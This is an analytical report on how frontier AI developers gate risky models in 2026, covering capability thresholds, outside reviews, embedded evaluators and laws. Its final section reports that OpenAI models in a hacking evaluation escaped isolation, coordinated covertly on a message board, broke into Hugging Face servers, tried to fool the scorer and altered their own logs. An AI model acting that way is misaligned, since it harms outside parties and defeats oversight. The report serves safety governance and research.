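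Anthropic had already written in its documentation for Opus 4.6 that the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations but had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. However, one of the five never answered the question directly, and in its original review METR (2026) objected to Anthropic counting this person as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public version.

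METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. The conclusion was probably right, but someone deciding whether to release the model with only the survey would have had little basis for it. The evidence from public use came after the release, so it couldn't have informed that decision.

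The choice of respondents also matters. Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users, while this one deliberately included a wider range of staff, who gave more modest estimates of how much the model helped them. A broader sample better represents the average employee, but a threshold concerns what a model can do, and the people who get the most out of it are better placed to judge that.

A larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%", as METR recommends, would be better, but it would still collect opinions, not measurements. The rule of three doesn't apply, because 16 colleagues judging one model are not 16 independent trials. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

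### From faster researchers to faster progress

The threshold that replaced the old ones is whether AI progress has doubled, so a developer has to estimate the effect on the whole company from what staff say about their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace of progress means an 81-fold improvement in a year. If computing power triples as usual, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' progress in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the pace of discovery grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.

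With these assumptions, if AI multiplies researchers' work by u, overall progress speeds up by:

(1 + √u) / 2

In the February survey, staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The median gives u = 2 and progress about 1.2 times as fast as normal. The highest estimate gives u = 8 and progress about 1.9 times as fast, close to the doubling in the new threshold. How reassuring the survey is therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right.

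Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times the labour, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff had informally reported a figure of about 12 for the company's internal models. The figures are close, but the first rests on the convenient simplification that labour and computing power matter equally, and the second rests on self-reports, which METR had just warned about.

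Kwa (2026), also at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by using Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output if the code was as good and as concise as before, but some colleagues at METR disagreed. A doubling would again put overall progress at only about 1.2 times normal, so the public evidence that summer was compatible with a company being either far from the threshold or nearly at it.

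Webull notes that Anthropic became less confident in its own assessment over the same period because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. In August, Anthropic still estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two.

The answer also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz lists speed-up estimates that rose from at least 1.5 in the documents for one autumn release to about 1.7 in those for another, and to about 1.9 once Anthropic's unreleased models were included. From the released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, so an outside evaluator without access to the unreleased models would have had less reason to worry.

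METR had access to the evidence Anthropic had redacted and still gave a wide range. It reported that much of this evidence could be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. More access narrowed the disagreement about the facts but didn't produce a measurement precise enough for a threshold set at exactly two.

### When the tests run out

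In November 2026, METR reported that this was a general problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

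Tests lose precision near the limit of what they can measure. In the spring, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had guessed how long a person would need. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which amounts to over a year of progress if task length doubles every four months. The test could therefore hardly distinguish the model from one a year ahead of it.

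Harder tasks help, but people have to do them first to provide a human comparison. If three skilled people each attempt 20 tasks of 25 hours, together they need 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one person's work. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the tasks would have to be eight times as long a year later, and the same comparison would take one person six years. Evaluators will probably have to use fewer people or rely more on estimates, both of which make the results less certain.

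Some of the most important abilities also can't be tested against an answer key. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the more open-ended tests but said much more work was needed.

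These weaknesses suggest that people were still supplying much of the judgement in AI research, but they don't rule out a dangerous acceleration. METR had pointed out in its review of the February report that AI could speed up research enormously by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In February, Anthropic did not think Opus 4.6 could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence, but the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that awareness of being evaluated "may be more prevalent than we believe".

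### What to do when the tests can't tell

A gate's default rule matters a great deal if many results will be ambiguous. A developer can proceed unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, or add safeguards unless someone shows that it is safe, and both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear.

Suppose, as before, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The tests correctly flag 20 of the dangerous models, wrongly clear 10, and leave 70 unresolved. Of the 900 safe models, the tests clear 540 and leave 360 unresolved. These numbers are invented, but the size of the unresolved group is consistent with Anthropic's experience.

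| | Proceed unless danger is shown | Add safeguards unless safety is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released without stronger safeguards | 80 | 10 |
| Safe models given safeguards they don't need | 0 | 360 |
| Share of models without stronger safeguards that are dangerous | 8.2% | 1.8% |

Requiring proof of safety adds safeguards to 430 more models, 70 of which are dangerous. If the safeguards prevent 80% of the harm from a dangerous model, the requirement is worthwhile when that harm is more than about eight times the cost of safeguarding one model. A weapon that could kill thousands of people easily meets this condition. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards at reasonable cost.

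The classifiers also stop legitimate biologists, though, so Anthropic exempts some of them. By February, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. If the laboratory trial is a fair guide, Opus 4 may not have needed the safeguards when it came out, at least against novices. Under the other rule, Anthropic would have spared its customers some trouble in 2025, but might not have had working classifiers when stronger models arrived.

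The rule that requires proof of safety also creates less false confidence. In the example, if the developer waits for proof of danger, 980 models go ahead without stronger safeguards, 430 of them only because nobody could tell whether they were dangerous. A customer who hears that a model "passed" can't tell whether it is one of these or one of the 550 that the tests cleared. If the developer requires proof of safety, only those 550 go ahead without stronger safeguards.

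It also gives the developer a better reason to test well, because the company has to pay for safeguards whenever its tests are too weak to settle whether the model is safe. Under a rule that lets the company proceed until someone finds danger, it benefits from a test that finds nothing.

But the developer still decides what evidence is enough to show safety. Under its old policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was safe for AI research as well as biology, and it met this requirement for Opus 4.6 with a survey that METR considered inadequate. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to find models safe, and under this rule that pressure is strongest when the next safeguards are very expensive. Someone outside the company could reduce the problem by setting the standard of evidence before the tests begin.

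The wording of a threshold can also reverse the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, a model had to be sufficiently far below the threshold to avoid the stricter safeguards. An estimated speed-up of 1.97 could hardly have met that condition for a threshold of two. Yet in August 2026 Anthropic treated the new AI-research threshold as not met, and the projects attached to it did not become due until November, when the company declared that it had crossed the threshold.

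Adding safeguards can also make a developer less interested in testing its models. Anthropic reserves its expensive planning trial for models below the frontier, where the result could change which safeguards they get. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it means the trial figure for its most capable model in February 2026 came from a model released nine months earlier.

Finally, the safeguards have to work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. Anthropic's February assessment had relied on those classifiers, and the company now judged the chemical and biological risk to be worse than it had thought, though still no higher than low. A developer that adds safeguards because it can't measure the danger should test them as regularly as it tests its models, and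 after every change to the products they run in.

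## Who decides, who checks and what the law requires

When tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves what to do with it, and no regulator or outside evaluator has to agree before a release. Evaluators now see much more than they did a year ago, and some of the companies' promises have become legal duties, but developers still set most of the terms.

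### Who can say no

The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | In-house specialists, who draft the Risk Report | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff who test the model and write its safety case |
| Who recommends | Colleagues, and usually outside experts, comment on the draft | A Safety Advisory Group | No separate body |
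| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | A corporate governance body |
| What the board may do | Approve or refuse in one situation, otherwise receive the decision | Reverse a decision | Nothing specified |
| Who outside the company has a veto | Nobody, though a trust must approve in the same situation as the board | Nobody | Nobody |

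Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors to the company's board, and its members own no shares. The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create. If the two executives conclude that Anthropic's own models pose little risk, they can approve the report themselves and tell the board and the trust afterwards. An admission of high risk can therefore get more scrutiny than a finding of low risk, even though a mistaken finding of low risk can lead to the release of a dangerous model.

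Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a regular cycle rather than with each release. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual decisions, and Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already covered.

OpenAI's board has more power on paper. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of OpenAI, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The nine would have to weigh public safety against the interests of investors to whom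 they also owe duties.

Google DeepMind says the least about who decides. Its February 2025 framework named several internal councils that might approve a response when a model neared a threshold, but it doesn't make clear who would make the final decision.

All three companies have some assurance, in IPA's sense of an independent review given to the gatekeeper, but most of it comes from the gatekeeper's colleagues. OpenAI's leaders, for example, appoint the Safety Advisory Group that advises them. Endorsement, a manager's signed statement that the work was done properly, is harder to find. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer take responsibility for the decision, but its policy doesn't require the head of testing to endorse the tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, comes a little closer to endorsement by requiring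 the company to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. That record would be more useful if a named manager had to sign it and list any tests that the team cut short.

### Reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the AI-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time. Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August 2026 report and thought it should at least do so for the next one.

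In August, Anthropic put its speed-up just below the threshold, so under the first condition the policy required no review of the report. A second opinion would help most when a result is that close to the threshold. Anthropic later announced that it had met the threshold, which may make reviews compulsory from now on. That isn't certain, because the company based its decision partly on models it expected to build, and the rule applies to models that have already crossed the threshold.

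METR has nevertheless published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. Its access has varied a good deal:

- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. The report argued that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage.
- In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw an unredacted version, then a revised one that it expected Anthropic to publish in similar form.
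- In May, METR reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research, with some extra private material. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report to go on. Its updated review, which covered Anthropic's planned corrections, still found the support inadequate.
- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight.
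- In November, METR reviewed the August section on automated research, this time with extensive private data.

For the last of these, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of two and a half full-time people, or about 27 person-weeks, and held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

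This access revealed uncertainty that the public could not have seen. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. Both versions can be honest, but someone who read only the public one would have been too sure that the company was below its threshold.

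These reviews led to corrections and clearer wording, but none led Anthropic to withdraw a finding that the risk was low. METR agreed with that finding in both May and November. METR's November reviews may have influenced Anthropic's declaration five days later that it had met the AI-research threshold, though the company had already warned investors that it might. Opinions at METR differed on whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought in November that it seemed to have done so, though most of the researchers involved leaned against the view that it had by July.

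The reviews also come too late to work as a gate. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published its two reviews 97 and 113 days after that date. Anthropic's policy causes some of this delay. The company sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and they have 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive five weeks after the executives decide. Anthropic says it will try to have the review done before the board's, which would make it much more valuable.

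METR does some work before releases, but on a smaller scale. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 came out, METR (2026) had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR then approved the final text.

Google also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Each company approved which of its private information METR could publish. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and did not tie it to releases, so it too can inform a company's decisions but isn't timed to coincide with them.

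### Evaluators with desks inside the company

The terms improved in October 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic used neither power and prompted only small changes. Under the new terms, set out in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff.

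Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though a bank can't choose its regulator or end the examination, and Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. It has also brought in SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, and that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators. An evaluator that has spent $1 billion on this business will want to keep its customers, which is a reason to give more weight to METR's unpaid work where it conflicts with Accenture's.

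OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of what each will do:

| Assessor | What it examines | How it will work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
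| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and fix problems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including what the company's tests missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December |

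Goodfire's role sounds more like technical help than an independent check. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The other three are assessing claims that OpenAI would otherwise judge alone.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions. OpenAI screens each team member for security problems and conflicts of interest before approving them, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. OpenAI's general rules also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

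The committee gets the full findings, but OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove private information from its report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction makes it harder for outsiders to judge a gate, because a company's newest and most capable models are usually unreleased.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement.

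The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could keep the most useful evidence out of the reports. At Macondo and Texas City, people on site had seen the readings that a later reviewer would have needed. If an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, there may be no document to prove it. OpenAI would then have to confirm its own failure before Apollo could publish the details.

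These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

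In September, OpenAI set out its own principles for assessors, which include giving the company time to fix a problem before they publish it (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is normal practice for security flaws, but it means a warning could reach the public after a release it should have affected.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December, Nightingale's researchers were warning that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Even then, the pilot would have some value if Apollo said clearly that its result was inconclusive and readers didn't mistake that for a pass. Announcing four respected assessors raises public confidence immediately, months before any of them has found anything.

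### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

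Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were permitted to share. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and safety staff handle some of the most sensitive ones. The case does show that staff and management disagreed about what an employee may tell an outside evaluator, only five weeks before OpenAI announced that METR would work on its premises. Neither side has said the researchers were fired for objecting to a release, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI does this.

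The effect on other employees could matter more than the dispute itself. Suppose five people notice the same flaw in a test, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 83%. If the dismissals make people more cautious and each person's chance falls to 10%, the overall chance falls to 41%. These figures are invented, and a dismissal for a real leak might discourage nobody. But a gate relies on such reports, and management would not see those that people withheld.

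Written protections for employees who raise concerns help somewhat, though employees will judge them mainly by what happens to the first people who use them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* treats AI safety as a separate category of concern and has sections on retaliation and on reporting outside the company. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously to an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a board member if the report is about that officer. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate.

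### Three laws and what they demand of a gate

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, is the first American law centred on scaling policies. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to comply.

| | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Largest penalty |
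|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Go ahead only if the developer judges the risk acceptable by criteria it has set in advance | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

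SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations. Such a company must describe how it sets capability thresholds, how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and whether it uses outside evaluators. It must then do what it has described. It must also report serious incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or require anyone to stop at them. It also defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, so a developer that improves its methods instead of using more power could build a dangerous model that falls outside the definition.

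New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The ban would have been a real gate, with a standard that the developer didn't set, although courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

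The EU code is the only one of the three that contains a gate. A company that signs it must not continue developing, releasing or using a model unless the company finds the risk acceptable, and must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. It must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. The code's weakness is that the developer proposes and applies the criteria. A company may also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show another way that it complies with the Act.

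OpenAI's framework for complying with the California and EU rules shows how much discretion this leaves companies. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out, which is the safer of the two default rules compared earlier. But OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment", it "may" consult outside experts, and most of its risk levels for loss of control are still exploratory. To prove a violation, an official would have to show that OpenAI made the judgment in bad faith or didn't make it at all.

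### Whether legal duties make a gate harder to pass

The case for these laws is that they give companies a legal reason to keep their promises. Before 2026, a company that broke its own scaling policy risked bad publicity, but in California it now risks an investigation, which gives its lawyers a reason to side with its safety staff. That should raise s, the chance that a detection leads to a stop, at least where the policy clearly requires one.

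The small fines make this less convincing in America. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, and a new model would raise that by 5%. Delaying the launch for three months to finish the safeguards would cost it $125 million in revenue, which is 125 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million, but a company that cared only about money would still wait only if it put its chance of receiving the full fine above about 42%. The calculation understates the pressure to wait, because launching early could also bring lawsuits and anger customers, and most executives care about more than fines, but the American fines are too small to have much effect by themselves.

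Vague wording in a developer's framework can also make violations hard to establish. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. The law gave the complaint some force, since a few months earlier it would have been only about a broken promise. But OpenAI had written the rule, so it could plausibly explain what the rule had meant.

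Critics of laws that require developers to follow their own safety frameworks say these laws reward developers for promising little, because a less demanding framework is easier to obey. There is some sign of this in how the companies organise their documents. OpenAI keeps its legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it says may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents, and its safety roadmap is nonbinding. Companies can therefore put their strongest promises in documents that regulators may find harder to enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might still cover those promises, but a company that breaks a promise it honestly meant to keep hasn't necessarily misled anyone.

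Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. This is probably not a good example of the same thing, because Karnofsky began pushing for the change before California had passed the law.

Evidence about compliance is thin, and most of it predates these laws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on whether their public conduct matched promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study could count only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, but nobody outside could check.

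Anthropic has promised a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review should catch a late report or a failure to inform the board. It covers only procedure, so it won't show whether the tests were any good, and the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft might have passed a similar review.

The laws probably make it harder for a developer to break its own rules quietly, but they do little to stop it from weakening those rules openly. SB 53 gives a company 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and explain the change. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new one, and announce the change a few weeks later without breaking that part of the law. Anthropic voluntarily goes further by publishing changes to its scaling policy no later than the day they take effect. Legislators could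 close this gap by requiring the waiting period suggested earlier for weaker thresholds.

The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks when they have good reason to believe there is a danger and report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators. If an employee thinks METR or Apollo has missed something, SB 53 protects them for telling a government office, which may have nobody able to judge the claim, but not for telling the evaluators, who could judge it.

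## Auditing real decisions: OpenAI from July to November 2026

Rules about who decides and who checks matter only if they change what a company does with a dangerous model. OpenAI's decisions from July to November 2026 are an unusually good test of whether they do. After its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI published a long account of what went wrong, and over the next four months it had to decide what to do with several powerful models.

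An outsider can ask seven questions about each decision:

1. Was the threshold fixed before the result? A company that chooses the pass mark afterwards can pass anything.
2. Could the evidence have gone the other way? A test that has given both good and bad results is more convincing than one that every model passes.
3. What was already committed? Launch dates, running experiments and promises to customers all add momentum.
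4. Who could say no, and did the bad news reach them?
5. Did the check come before people were exposed to the risk? Testing can itself expose people outside the company.
6. Did the decision change anything, compared with what the company would have done anyway?
7. Was it revisited when new evidence came?

A decision below counts as "caught" if OpenAI found a danger and held back the model or the work because of it. It counts as "missed" if OpenAI carried on despite a danger that its staff saw or its checks should have found. The rest are "not determinable" from public evidence. Most of that evidence comes from OpenAI, so the company's admissions are more credible than its reassurances.

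### The July tests

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

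OpenAI did not know at first that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its models' role on 20 July and disclosed it publicly a day later.

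Some of OpenAI's usual checks did not apply to these tests. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Check | Did it cover the July tests? |
|---|---|
| Safeguards used in released products, such as classifiers and automatic review of risky actions | No |
| Monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work | No, although it covered many large training runs and most internal use of coding agents |
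| Isolation from the internet | Yes, but the models found a way around it |
| General security monitoring of OpenAI's network | Partly. It raised an alert on 27 June and another on 19 July, but did not reveal the attack while it was happening |

OpenAI had left the product safeguards off on purpose because, according to its first account of the incident, it wanted to measure the most the models could do (OpenAI, 2026). That is a good reason, because a test with the safeguards on could make a model look less capable than it is. But testing without them can expose outsiders to a model at its most dangerous. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and tools could make models over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. A developer that removes this much protection for a test needs much stronger isolation and monitoring to compensate.

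The written policy didn't clearly require that. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for a model that reaches "Critical". OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High for hacking. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would never have reached a release gate.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had described this gap 18 months earlier. It argued that testing models before release does not catch misbehavior during training or internal use, and compared the models to dangerous pathogens, which researchers must secure from the start of their work.

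The formula for the catch rate assumed that every dangerous model arrives at the gate. If only a share k of the dangerous work does, the formula becomes:

c = k × d × s

A gate that covers half of the dangerous work catches only 15% of it with the earlier illustrative values of 60% for d and 50% for s. A release gate has a k of zero for a research model that will never be released. OpenAI could have had perfect release tests and a very strict board without preventing the attack on Hugging Face.

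### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to stop the models before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent (a copy of a model working on a task) using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

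On 4 July, the agents overloaded the internal service they had been using, and it failed. The next day, the security team opened an incident, closed some of the routes the agents had used, and rebuilt the service, accidentally erasing the message board. The leaders handling the incident didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, the agents had built a new board.

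The decisions to continue on 27 June and to resume after 5 July both count as missed. In the formula, the failure was in s, because OpenAI had detected the behaviour. The crew at Macondo likewise had a reading that should have made them stop. However, OpenAI's staff were worse informed than that crew, because no one person seems to have had all the evidence. One team saw the problem in May, and a different team had to judge the outage in July.

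After 8 July, detection failed too. METR and the safety group Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages on the board and that 700 of those agents had joined the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. An alert also isn't enough by itself, as the events of 27 June showed.

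OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. For the most serious ones, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and it is the safer of the two defaults compared earlier. The company also said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

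METR and Redwood could not judge the missed decisions in their outside review because OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore left out the warnings in May and June and the response on 5 July. The public's information about those events comes from OpenAI.

Their review made an important correction to OpenAI's initial claim that the models broke into Hugging Face to find solutions to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer for any task, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. The agents also put a lot of effort into altering the logs of their own actions.

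Developers can hide test answers if models merely look for them online. But if models try to deceive the grader and rewrite the record, gatekeepers should worry that the evidence they receive may be false. Test records should therefore be kept where the model can't change them, and reviewers should check that they are.

ExploitGym also gave the models a reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Some may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. A safer evaluation would give a model credit for reporting that a task can't be done. OpenAI says it is now training models to report this.

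### Astra reaches "Critical"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

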